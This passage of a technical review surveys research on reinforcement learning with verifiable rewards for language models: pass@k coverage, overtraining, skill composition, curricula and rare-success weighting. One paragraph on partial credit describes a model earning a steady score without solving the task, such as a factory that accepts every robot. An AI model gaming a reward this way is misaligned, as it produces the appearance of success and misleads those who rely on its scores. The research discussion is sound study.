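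The definition also excludes some possible discoveries. If the base model never solves a problem but leaves even one of its eight attempts unfinished, Yang attributes any improvement to finishing or reliability. Counting those problems as unsolved would raise ProRL v2's reach to 6.7 points. Among such problems that the trained models solved, the base models solved fewer than half when given 64,000 tokens, so running out of tokens doesn't fully explain their failures. Distillation had also already strengthened the base models of the 20 trained models, so there may have been less left for reinforcement learning to discover.

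### Why coverage shrinks

Raising the pass rate on a problem can't lower its pass@k. So if training lowers a model's overall pass@k, it must have lowered the pass rate on some problems, even if the average pass rate rose. Suppose a test has 90 problems with a pass rate of 30% and 10 with a pass rate of 1%. Training doubles the first rate to 60% but cuts the second to 0.05%. Pass@1 rises from 27% to 54%, while pass@256 falls from 99% to 91%.

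Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the loss to what they call overtraining, meaning continued training on problems that can no longer add to coverage. For a problem with pass rate $p$, the benefit of a small increase is

$$\frac{d}{dp}\big[1-(1-p)^k\big]=k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The derivative of pass@$k$ with respect to $p$, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. At $k=256$, this is about 198 when $p$ is 0.001 but almost zero when $p$ is 1/8. Once a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, it is usually almost certain to solve it within 256. Ordinary RLVR keeps training on that problem anyway, and those updates change the parameters the model uses for every other problem.

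Researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 passes through the MATH training set. The share of training problems the model solved in at least seven of eight attempts rose from 16% to 64%, so most of the later training went to problem it had nearly mastered. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Most newly solved problems appeared early in training, and the model lost the ability to solve a growing number of others later.

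To test the explanation, Chen, Zheng and colleagues changed which problems the model trained on. When it trained only on problems it already solved more often, pass@256 fell further. They then gave the most weight to problems with few or no observed successes and stopped training on the rest. With this method, pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four benchmarks, and on AIME 2025 it rose from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems. Pass@1 was about two points lower than with GRPO on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench. Stopping training after five passes also preserved much of the coverage.

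Training can also narrow the range of solutions to a single problem. Suppose a model has one adjustable score per solution, and gives one correct solution a probability of 20%, another 2%, and various wrong ones the remaining 78%. If correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.22. The policy gradient moves each score in proportion to the solution's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The common solution's score therefore rises in proportion to 0.2 × 0.78 = 0.156, and the rare one's in proportion to 0.02 × 0.78 = 0.0156. Both solutions become more likely at first, but the gap between them grows. A model that has almost stopped using the rare method may then fail on another problem that needs it.

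Less random sampling explains only part of the loss of variety. Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature, the setting that controls how often it picks unlikely tokens, until its outputs were as varied as the base model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Other changes to the training didn't fix the problem either. Raising the number of attempts per group from 8 to 32 helped a little, while adding a small penalty for moving away from the base model left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128.

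Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, trace the problem to pretraining. Primacy bias is a network's tendency to keep relying on what it learned first. They studied it in a small image classifier, where they could control everything the network had seen. They pretrained the network on handwritten digits, some much more common than others, then trained it with GRPO. The pretrained network lost coverage, but one that started GRPO from random parameters did not. The more uneven the pretraining data, the longer the network took to learn the rare digits.

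For language models, they tested whether reinforcement learning changes a model's internal representations or mostly reuses existing ones. If a model stays close to its starting parameters $\theta_0$, a linear approximation should predict its outputs $f$:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_0}(x)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

For four models trained with reinforcement learning, this came close to the real output probabilities, with a KL divergence of 0.04 to 0.13. For two models after SFT, the divergence was 13 and 18. The difference fits the idea that reinforcement learning mainly adjusts how a model uses what it already represents. However, the SFT models may have trained on much more new material, which could also explain the gap.

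In a more direct experiment, Nguyen and colleagues divided the MATH training problems by how often Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct solved them, leaving out those still unsolved after training. They then trained separate models on the easy problems, the hard problems and the full set.

| Training problems | OlympiadBench, pass@128 | Minerva, pass@128 | MATH-500, pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 68.8% | 53.9% | 94.3% |
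| Full set | 67.9% | 48.8% | 93.2% |
| Easy only | 66.4% | 49.2% | 92.5% |
| Hard only | 69.9% | 53.0% | 94.5% |

Training on hard problems preserved coverage much better, although its gains over the base model were small. When Nguyen and colleagues extended that training from 512 to 2,048 steps, overall pass@128 fell. The model kept improving on problems its base had never solved, but it gradually got worse at easier ones. This could explain why prolonged training looks better on unfamiliar puzzles than on standard mathematics, since a model that solves few problems at the start has little room to get worse.

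### Models larger than 32 billion parameters

The evidence on coverage comes from fairly small open models. The overtraining experiments used models with 7 billion parameters, the primacy-bias training runs used models with 3 billion, and the largest models in the before-and-after comparisons had 32 billion. Wen and colleagues note that the cost of RLVR has kept most research at or below that size.

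The training runs are small too. Cheng and colleagues' main runs made about 1.6 million attempts each, compared with more than 100 million for Beam. More attempts could produce much rarer solutions, so small runs may understate what large-scale reinforcement learning can discover. But longer training can cause more forgetting, as it did in the 3-billion-parameter experiment.

There is only weak evidence that reach increases with model size. In Yang's physics tests, four of the five models with at least 7 billion parameters had a reach of 0.9 to 1.3 points, more than any smaller model. Part of that came from how the grader treated the form of an answer. A more lenient grader reduced the 32-billion-parameter model's reach from 1.3 points to 0.4.

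The results frontier developers publish on how performance grows with training don't settle the question. Cheng and colleagues note, for example, that Meta's report on its Muse Spark model shows training scores rising steadily with more reinforcement learning. Scores could rise because the model solves the same problems more reliably, because it solves problems it couldn't solve before, or both. Separating these explanations would require many attempts from the same model before and after reinforcement learning, and outside researchers can't sample the earlier version of a closed model unless its developer gives them access.

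## How reinforcement learning builds new procedures from known steps

If the steps of a task are independent and a model gets each one right with probability $s$, it completes a chain of $n$ steps with probability $s^n$. Moderate gains on single steps therefore produce very large gains on long chains. A model that gets each step right half the time will complete a chain of twenty steps about once in a million attempts. If training raises its success rate to 95% per step, it will complete the chain 36% of the time.

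| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 80% | 33% | 1.2% |
| 90% | 59% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% |

Practice on the twenty-step problem itself would do almost nothing for a model that succeeds at 50% of steps. With 16 attempts per group, about one group in 65,000 would contain a success. But the same model solves three-step problems 12.5% of the time, so 88% of its groups on those problems would be informative. As with two-digit and four-digit multiplication, practice on the short problems could bring the long ones within reach. (Real chains follow the formula only roughly. A model that catches its own mistakes will do better, and a model that finds later steps harder than earlier ones will do worse.)

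### Whether a reliable chain is a new ability

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, argue that a model that fails a problem however often it tries lacks the ability to solve it, so a model that starts solving the problem reliably has gained an ability. For anyone using the model, this is hard to dispute, because a success rate of one in a million is useless in practice.

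The other answer is that the base model could already perform every step, and training only made it more consistent. That consistency can't improve much once every step succeeds nearly every time, and the model still can't solve a problem that needs even one step it can't perform.

If combining steps requires no skill beyond doing each step, a model that practices only single steps should also be able to combine them. Researchers can test this.

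Wang and colleagues did so with four invented systems of symbols, including one based on Rubik's Cube moves and one on the rotors of an Enigma machine. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with GRPO on problems with a single operation, then tested them on chains of two to five operations. The base models had failed some of the test problems in all 128 attempts. After training, 22.6% of those problems had a pass rate of at least 12.5%, and the average pass rate within that 22.6% was about 60%. Multiplying the measured success rates of the individual steps also predicted success on whole chains, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

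This supports the idea that making each step more reliable can be enough, and suggests that the base models could already solve some of these problems, but only rarely. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a five-step chain about once in 412 attempts, and has a 73% chance of failing 128 times in a row.

The chains in this test repeat one kind of operation, so there is little to learn about combining different steps. When a task mixes different steps, practicing only the individual steps is much less effective.

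### Nested functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that change a string of characters, and gave them meaningless names. For example, func_16 removes adjacent repeats, turning "aab" into "ab", and func_15 puts each character between quotation marks, turning "ab" into "«a»«b»". The model has to predict the output of a nested expression such as func_15(func_16("aab")), which is "«a»«b»". Reversing the order gives "«a»«a»«b»", so the model has to apply the functions in the right order as well as know what each one does.

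The researchers first taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the single functions by rejection fine-tuning, which samples a model's attempts, keeps the correct ones and trains the model to predict their text. They showed the model each function's code while it wrote its solutions, then removed the code from the prompts before fine-tuning, so the model had to remember what each function name meant. They then used GRPO to train the model on combinations of one set of functions, rewarding only a correct final string. They tested it on combinations of the other functions, which it had learned singly but never combined during reinforcement learning.

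Reinforcement learning on single functions raised accuracy on them to about 90%, but the model solved fewer than 25% of problems that nested two functions and almost none that nested three. If nesting required only getting each function right, the model should have solved about 81% of the two-function problems and 73% of the three-function problems.

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems raised accuracy on three-function problems from about 5% to 30%, and on four-function problems from 1% to 15%, although training included no problems with more than two functions. The improvement also carried over to the unrelated Countdown puzzle, whose basic operations the model could already perform.

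Yuan and colleagues had another language model sort the responses to three-function problems by type of error. Before this training, more than half of the responses ignored the nesting and worked on a single function, and more than a third misread the structure. Afterwards, the trained model never ignored the nesting, and most of its remaining errors were about what a particular function does. This training had taught it a general way to read nested expressions, which practice on single functions had not.

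Next-token training on the same two-function problems didn't achieve this. Several rounds of rejection fine-tuning reached 15% on new two-function problems, compared with 64% for reinforcement learning, and never exceeded 2.6% on three-function problems.

On five-function problems, the pass@k curves also moved apart as the number of attempts grew. The model trained on one- and two-function problems led the starting model by 4 percentage points with one attempt and by about 25 points with 1,024. On one- and two-function problems, the gap narrowed with more attempts, much as in Yue and colleagues' benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that earlier studies found little new ability because they used problems that base models could already solve with enough attempts.

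The starting model already solved some of the two-function problems, so training had early successes to reinforce.

### Why practice on single steps can fall short

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, fine-tuned a model on worked three-function problems from a version of the same task. They then gave copies of it equal amounts of reinforcement learning on either single functions or three-function combinations. On unseen four-function problems, accuracy rose from 4.8% to 14.8% after training on single functions and to 42.6% after training on combinations.

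Greater depth also makes a problem longer, and Park, Kaur and Arora note in *How does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that researchers often conflate combining skills with handling longer problems. He, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, using operations on lists, trees and other data structures. In a single-step problem, the model might have to insert 4 at position 2 of [1, 2, 3], counting from zero, to get [1, 2, 4, 3]. In a longer one, it might then have to delete the first item and insert 5 at position 1 to get [2, 5, 4, 3].

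Practice on single insertions helped slightly with chains of only insertions, but practice on single operations gave little or no benefit on chains that mixed insertions and deletions. The gap was widest on problems where the model had to work out several intermediate results separately and combine them later. Models got nearly all the individual steps right, but the whole-problem accuracy of the model trained on single steps quickly fell to almost zero as the problems grew. Practice on whole sequences improved performance on sequences and mostly preserved or improved performance on single steps.

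He and colleagues trace this partly to situations that arise in the middle of a chain but rarely in single-step practice. Let $\epsilon$ be the error rate on single-step problems and $C$ a coverage factor, which is larger when practice rarely includes the situations that arise in chains. They prove that

$$P(\text{chain fails})\le C\,\epsilon.$$

For a chain of $T$ steps that the model has some chance of completing, $C$ is at least $T$. With a 1% error rate and practice that matches a twenty-step chain perfectly, the bound is 20%. But a model that always fails in one situation that makes up 0.5% of the practice problems can still have 99.5% single-step accuracy, and it will fail every chain that passes through that situation.

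### Shorter procedures

Llama's earlier training included a lot of code, so it may already have learned something about nested functions before Yuan and colleagues trained it. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem by training a small model from scratch on an artificial language in which they could check every step.

The language has 20 letters and a set of rules for replacing a letter with a longer string. For example, "a" can become "qs", "q" can become "nd", and "s" can become "iq". The model learned from long random sequences of such replacements, forwards and backwards, one rule at a time. During reinforcement learning, it had to shrink a string to a single letter. With these rules, it can turn "ndiq" into "qiq", then "qs", then "a". The reward depended only on the output format and the final letter, so the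 model could earn it even after an invalid step.

Each solution had to fit within 256 tokens. A rule-by-rule solution fit for the easiest problems, but it was one step longer at each higher level of difficulty, so the model had to find a shortcut. Before reinforcement learning, the model solved only 10, 3, 1, 0 and 0 of the 16 problems at the five levels, with 1,024 attempts per problem. After training, it could solve problems at the two hardest levels with 16 attempts.

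Because the researchers knew all the rules, they could see how the model's method changed. At first it got better at applying single rules. From about 5,000 training iterations, it increasingly merged consecutive steps, such as turning "nds" into "a" without first writing "qs". By about 12,500 iterations, it used these merged steps more often than single rules. Later, it also began making independent replacements in a single step, such as turning "ndiq" directly into "qs". It reused many of the merged steps on later problems, so they had become part of its regular method.

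Rejection fine-tuning improved faster at first, then stopped improving while reinforcement learning continued. It also led the model to try plenty of shortcuts, but many of them broke the rules. An invalid step can appear in an attempt that still ends in the right letter, and rejection fine-tuning then trains the model to repeat it. GRPO also looks at the failures. In a group of $G$ attempts with $n$ successes, if a kind of step appears in $k^+$ successes and $k^-$ failures, the direction of the push on that step depends on

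$$\frac{k^+}{n}-\frac{k^-}{G-n}.$$

Suppose two of four attempts succeed, and an invalid shortcut appears in one success and both failures. The shortcut's share of successes minus its share of failures is 0.5 − 1, or −0.5, so GRPO discourages it. Rejection fine-tuning trains only on the two successes, so it copies the shortcut from one of them. The methods differ because they learn from a few attempts at a time. With unlimited samples and very small updates, they would push the model in the same direction, because the policy gradient is itself an average over successful attempts.

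### Simplifying circuits with Qwen3-4B

Abdulsalam and colleagues then repeated the test with Qwen3-4B, a pretrained language model, on logic circuits. A circuit is a series of gates, each of which computes a true or false value from earlier ones. The symbol $\oplus$ means "exactly one of the two is true". If the first gate is $B\oplus B$ and the second applies $\oplus$ to $A$ and the result, the model can simplify the first to 0 and then the second to $A$. The shortcut is to simplify $A\oplus(B\oplus B)$ to $A$ in one step.

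The gates had arbitrary names, and SFT taught the model what they meant and how to remove one at a time. SFT showed none of the shortcuts that the researchers later studied. The model had 128 tokens for each solution. After SFT, it solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solutions fit within that limit, but it rarely solved circuits with longer step-by-step solutions, even with 1,024 attempts each. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of the 40 circuits at each of four increasing lengths, with 16 attempts per circuit. Each of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut and contained no invalid steps.

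The token limit made these circuits hard, so the SFT model could presumably have solved many of them the slow way with more tokens. The experiment therefore shows a model finding a more efficient procedure rather than solving problems it previously had no means to solve. But the procedure appears to be new, and the model could apply it more widely than training required.

| Shortcut | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses in new circuits |
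|---|---|---|
| $X\oplus(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
| $X\wedge(Y\oplus\neg Y)\to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X\vee(Y\oplus Y)\to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X\wedge Y)\vee X\to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

($\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not".) The first three shortcuts remove a part of the circuit that always has the same value, so the third is a small extension of the first two. The fourth is based on a different idea, and Qwen never used it, even though it is a standard law of logic that Qwen had very likely seen in pretraining. This makes it less likely that Qwen simply recalled the other three from a textbook.

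### Problems that need a different method

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for these limits in mathematics by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 1,000 problems at a time. After practicing two skills separately, the model often scored above 69% on each, but its score on problems that needed both usually rose by only a few points. For instance, practice on greatest common divisors and on polynomial roots did not improve its score on problems that combined them. Yuan and colleagues point out that this training never rewarded the model for combining skills, so the result fits their own failure when training on single functions.

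A harder set of problems resembled the training problems but needed a new approach. A training problem might be to count the five-letter words that can be made from three c's, two a's and two t's, which the model can do by working through the cases. The test version is to count the words of length $n$ that can be made from $n-1$ copies each of three letters. Working through the cases quickly becomes unmanageable as $n$ grows. It is quicker to count all $3^n$ words and subtract the three that repeat one letter throughout.

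After training, accuracy on such problems often remained at zero. On problems about the rank of a matrix, training raised accuracy on the familiar kind by 56 points but lowered it on the unfamiliar kind from 70% to 40%. The only clear gain on unfamiliar problems was 10 points, on variants that the old method could still solve. These were short training runs on a small model that is now old, so they are weak evidence of what larger runs can discover. But they show that rewarding a familiar method can make a model worse at problems that need a different one.

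Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, explain how this can happen even when a model already has every step it needs. In their simplified model, training on final answers makes a step more likely only if

$$\frac{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{the model takes the step})}{P(\text{right answer}\mid\text{it does something else})}>1.$$

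Suppose the correct first step leads to the right answer only 5% of the time because the model usually makes a mistake later, while a crude guess succeeds 20% of the time. The ratio of these success rates is 0.25, so training moves the model towards guessing. If the model could finish the solution 60% of the time after the correct first step, the ratio would be 3 and training would favour that step. Barzilai and colleagues prove that when correct steps have a clear enough advantage throughout the chain, the number of updates needed grows only with the square of the chain's length. Without that advantage, training can settle on the wrong chain even if some early attempts reach the right answer.

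### What demonstrations have to contain

The nested-function and circuit experiments show that demonstrations don't have to cover every combination of steps a model will use. But in both experiments, the model had learned the individual steps from worked examples before reinforcement learning began. The examples showed single functions in the first experiment and the removal of single gates in the second.

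Kong and colleagues left four functions out of the SFT examples but included every function in the later reinforcement learning. The model then reached 36% on unseen three-function combinations, compared with 55% when SFT had covered all the functions. Reinforcement learning widened the gap from 7 points after SFT alone to 19.

The examples also worked better when they showed functions in combination. After reinforcement learning, a model fine-tuned on two- and three-function solutions did better than one fine-tuned on single functions, even in tests of single functions. Performance on unseen combinations was best when supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used entirely different combinations, and worst when fine-tuning had already covered all those in the reinforcement learning set.

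The order of the steps mattered in the artificial language too. Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the pretraining text shortened a string several times in a row. When such runs were rare, reinforcement learning never reliably produced merged steps. Adding more shortening steps outside such runs didn't help, even when the total matched that of a successful version. The pretraining text had to include several steps in a row leading towards a simpler string, but it didn't have to include the shortcut that replaced them.

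Yuan and colleagues claim only that their model could combine parts it had learned from demonstrations, not that a model must learn the parts that way. In their task, learning the parts without demonstrations would be very slow, because a model that has never seen what func_16 does would have to guess its effect from the name alone before it had any success to reinforce.

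## Raising the success rate without demonstrations

A model that almost never solves a problem can get its first successes without seeing a worked solution, but it needs some other help. The simplest is more computation, which was often sufficient in the hammer puzzle. Other methods need a simulator, a way to grade partial progress, or easier versions of the task.

### Learning from scratch in games

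The best-known cases of learning without demonstrations come from board games. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero (2017) started with random moves, studied no human games, and later won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero soon extended the method to chess and shogi. Both programs learned by playing against themselves, which is called self-play. They searched ahead from each position and trained a neural network to predict which move the search would favour and who would win.

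Self-play gets around the problem of first successes because the opponent is always about as good as the player. A beginner who played only world champions would lose every game, and the results would teach it nothing. Two equally bad beginners each win about half their games. That is also the most informative win rate, since a group of attempts is most likely to contain both successes and failures when $p=1/2$. As the program improves, so does its opponent, and the win rate stays near one half. (Draws make this less exact in chess.)

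Minecraft has no such opponent. Getting a diamond takes thousands of actions, since a player must gather wood, make a series of better tools and dig deep underground. For OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT, 2022), contractors recorded about 2,000 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. A model trained on these recordings then inferred the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, and another model learned to imitate them. With reinforcement learning, the imitator learned to make diamond pickaxes, while a model that started the same reinforcement learning from random parameters earned almost no reward.

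A year later, DreamerV3 obtained diamonds without any human data. It learned to predict how the game would respond to its actions and practised in simulations built from those predictions. It also earned a point for each of twelve milestones, from the first log to the diamond, so it could start learning long before it found a diamond. VPT's task was different because it had to make a pickaxe, which takes three diamonds, using a mouse and keyboard like a human player. DreamerV3 had a simpler set of commands and could break blocks faster.

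Language tasks lack several features that make this possible. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, point out that these tasks have no simulator to evaluate intermediate progress, and that mathematical answers are usually either right or wrong. The model also has no evenly matched opponent, because an integral doesn't get easier when the model is weak. In Go, a player has at most 362 choices per turn and random play still produces a winner, whereas random tokens don't produce a sentence. Pretraining makes up for much of this, but it doesn't guarantee that a model will ever solve a particular hard problem.

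### Credit for passing some of the tests

Programming tasks allow partial credit, similar to Minecraft's milestones, because a program can pass some of its tests and fail others. Partial credit had made training work on the AIME problem in Clay and colleagues' experiment, but the model already solved that problem 4% of the time. *RL Grokking Recipe* tested partial credit on problems with no measured successes, drawn from a collection of programming tasks called DELTA.

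One group of tasks comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 puzzle game about building factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles, so the model couldn't have seen the solutions in pretraining. In the family called HAS, a factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a certain pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

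Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each, so its average pass rate was probably below about 0.02%. Training with GRPO made no progress when the researchers rewarded only programs that passed every test. They then rewarded the share of tests passed. That score levelled off after about 100 steps, when fewer than one program in 10,000 was fully correct. They switched back to the all-or-nothing reward, and for about 450 more steps less than 1% of programs were fully correct. Then the success rate rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved essentially all the test problems.

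A tiny increase in the success rate could have made this possible. Each step included 768 attempts, so even a success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced a correct program about every 13 steps. A 14-billion-parameter Nemotron model showed the same long plateau and sudden rise on HAS.

Partial credit alone wasn't enough, because a model can earn a steady score without learning to find the pattern. For example, a factory that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which accepting is correct. On PREPEND, a harder family of problems, the share of tests passed rose slightly and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Someone also has to write the tests, although a test specifies only what a program should do, not how to do it.

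What the model learned from DELTA carried over to some new problems but not others. On a different set of tasks, the researchers trained it to write simulations of bouncing balls, starting with problems it could sometimes solve. Its success rate then rose from almost zero to between 60% and 70% on several kinds of problems that combined skills it had practised separately. But it still solved almost none of the problems in which special starting conditions made the motion repeat exactly.

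Partial credit can also be misleading. In their path-finding task, Prakash and Buvanesh tried giving each step credit if it made a helper model more likely to finish the path. They tried two helpers, which could solve about 65% and 85% of the large graphs, and between 50% and 60% of the steps received a non-zero score. The model in training still never found a correct path, and it often filled its response with repeated characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model, so a step that was useful to a helper may not have been useful to the model. The method also needed a helper that could already solve the task.

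### Easier problems

The DELTA researchers also tried easier problems in place of partial credit. They trained the model first on basic Manufactoria puzzles, then on one of two intermediate families, and finally on HAS. The two intermediate families were about equally difficult, but only REGEX, where the factory must recognize repeating colour patterns, led to near-complete success on HAS. The success rate stayed low after practice on COMPR, where the factory must read colours as binary digits and compare the number with a threshold.

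An easier problem therefore has to share some of its method with the hard one, as the small graphs did in the path-finding experiment. *LILO* (Foster, Sims and colleagues, 2025) proposes selecting problems automatically, so that developers don't have to keep producing new ones of suitable difficulty as models improve.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, adjusted problem difficulty during training. They trained five models of 7 to 8 billion parameters for three rounds each. In each round, they gave the model 256 attempts at every training problem and sorted the problems by how long the first success took. They then ran GRPO on problems from a chosen range of difficulty, which usually included both very hard problems and some the model could already solve. The table shows average pass@256 for the five models.

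| Test | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 86.6% | 84.8% | 92.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 36.0% | 32.7% | 48.4% |
| AIME 2025 | 24.4% | 28.0% | 35.8% |

Across the three tests, the curriculum raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. Counting each model separately, base models failed all 256 attempts at a problem in 538 cases. The curriculum models solved 226 of these, but failed in 38 cases where the base model had succeeded.

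However, this curriculum did use demonstrations. In each round, after sorting the problems and before running GRPO, Cai and colleagues fine-tuned the student on 20 to 43 worked solutions from a teacher model. These covered problems that the student had solved only after dozens of attempts or not at all. They didn't test the curriculum without these solutions, so the experiment can't show how much of the gain came from the choice of problems.

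The test settings may also have lowered some models' scores. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which learned to reason at length through distillation, solved 78% of MATH-500 problems within 256 attempts, compared with 95% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. If a length limit was cutting off its answers, some of its improvement may have come from finishing more answers.

### Problems a model writes for itself

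If nobody has suitable easier problems, the model may be able to write them. Sundaram and colleagues tested this with SOAR, a method that uses two copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The teacher copy writes sets of 64 mathematics problems with answers, and the student copy trains on each set for ten steps of reinforcement learning. The teacher's reward is how much the student improves on a sample of real problems that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts.

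After each trial, the student normally returns to its earlier state. Once the teacher's average reward passes a threshold, one of the improved students becomes the new starting point, and the teacher then has to find problems that improve that student further. The teacher never sees the real problems. SOAR needs their final answers but no worked solutions.

The researchers then trained fresh copies of the model on the most useful sets, which contained 128 to 256 problems, as well as on real hard problems. They tested these copies on other MATH problems that the original model had failed 128 times.

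| Training problems | pass@1 | pass@32 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 7.5% |
| Hard problems only | 0.5% | 9.6% |
| Hard problems only, with groups four times as large | 1.4% | 12.4% |
| Hard problems and SOAR's problems | 1.7% | 18.9% |
| Hard problems and 128 ordinary MATH problems | 2.1% | 21.8% |

The first row shows that the model solved 7.5% of these problems within 32 new attempts without any training, so some of them were very hard for it but not impossible. SOAR therefore made rare successes more common, but the experiment doesn't show that it can start from a success rate of zero.

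A set of problems that SOAR developed for HARP, another collection of competition problems, also raised pass@32 on similarly hard OlympiadBench problems from 6.9% to 12.0%. Ordinary MATH problems raised it to 14.6%, so SOAR is most useful when developers don't have a good supply of easier problems.

Only about a third of the answers in SOAR's best sets were correct, according to a Claude model that checked them. Sundaram and colleagues compared SOAR with a teacher rewarded for writing moderately difficult problems. That teacher's answers were correct 55% of the time, but its problems were much less varied and helped less, giving a pass@32 of 14.1% on the hard MATH problems. Problems from one of three such teachers led to little or no progress on any of the tests. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that clear, varied problems matter more than correct answers, but they don't explain exactly what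 a student learns from trying to match a wrong answer.

Learning to write useful problems didn't make the teacher any better at solving the hard ones. The search used 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, 16 to 20 times as much computing as training one fresh student. The comparison with larger groups used only four times as many attempts per problem, so it doesn't rule out that ordinary training would work as well with much more computing.

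### Giving rare successes more weight

Ordinary RLVR maximizes the average pass rate, so raising one problem's pass rate from 0.1% to 1.1% counts the same as raising another's from 50% to 51%. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead maximizes the average logarithm of the pass rate. For one problem, the gradient is

$$\nabla\log p=\frac{1}{p}\nabla p,$$

so a pass rate of 0.1% multiplies the ordinary gradient by 1,000. Estimating this gradient exactly would take an unlimited number of attempts. The logarithm can also be written as a sum,

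$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},$$

in which $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ attempts all fail. With $N$ attempts, the method maximizes the first $N$ terms. It does this by averaging $\nabla\log\pi_\theta$ over the successful attempts only, dividing by the number of successes instead of by $N$. If there are no successes, the update is zero. On average, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by $(1-(1-p)^N)/p$.

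| Pass rate *p* | Weight with *N* = 16 | Weight with *N* = 1,000 | Weight with unlimited attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 14.9 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 15.9 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0.000001 | 16.0 | about 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

In ordinary RLVR, more attempts give a less noisy estimate of the same gradient. Here they also bring the objective closer to the logarithm and put more weight on hard problems.

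In practice, the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by that average. If one of sixteen attempts succeeds, it gets an advantage of +15 and each failure gets −1, compared with +3.9 and −0.26 in GRPO. If eight succeed, both methods give +1 and −1. The researchers report better results than GRPO in all their tests. They also report up to 20 times greater efficiency when the trained models make many attempts at mathematics problems and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer.

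This method can't help if every attempt fails. It may also amplify lucky guesses, because a lone correct answer gets a large weight even if the reasoning behind it is wrong.

Emphasizing rare successes can also make training unstable. Prakash and Buvanesh tested a different objective that rewards the model for succeeding at least once in several attempts. On medium-sized graphs that ordinary training could solve, this objective penalized failures so heavily that the model began repeating the same characters. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base model prevented the repetition, but the model still learned nothing.

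### Ranking attempts that all fail

Even if every attempt in a group fails, some may have explored more than others. Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, use this difference to train models that act in simulated environments. They tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and WebShop, a simulated shopping site. After each action, the environment returns an observation, such as the contents of a drawer. Their coverage score is the share of actions that lead to an observation the model hasn't already seen in that attempt:

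$$P=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[o_{t+1}\notin\{o_1,\dots,o_t\}\right],$$

where $T$ is the number of actions and $o_t$ is the observation before action $t$. The score gives no credit for repeating an action that changes nothing or returning to an earlier state.

Suppose four failed attempts have coverage scores of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.224. The method subtracts the average from each score, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by 0.3, giving advantages of about +0.40, +0.13, −0.13 and −0.40. If any attempt in the group earns a reward, the method drops the coverage scores and uses the ordinary advantages.

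Yang and colleagues added this rule to GRPO and to GiGPO, a related method that also compares individual steps. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the success rate on ALFWorld rose from 72.8% to 74.5% with GRPO and from 86.7% to 92.2% with GiGPO. On WebShop, it rose from 56.8% to 60.9% with GRPO and from 65.0% to 72.4% with GiGPO. When they assigned the coverage scores to the wrong attempts, GiGPO's ALFWorld result fell to 78.1%, so the benefit didn't come from just having any ranking.

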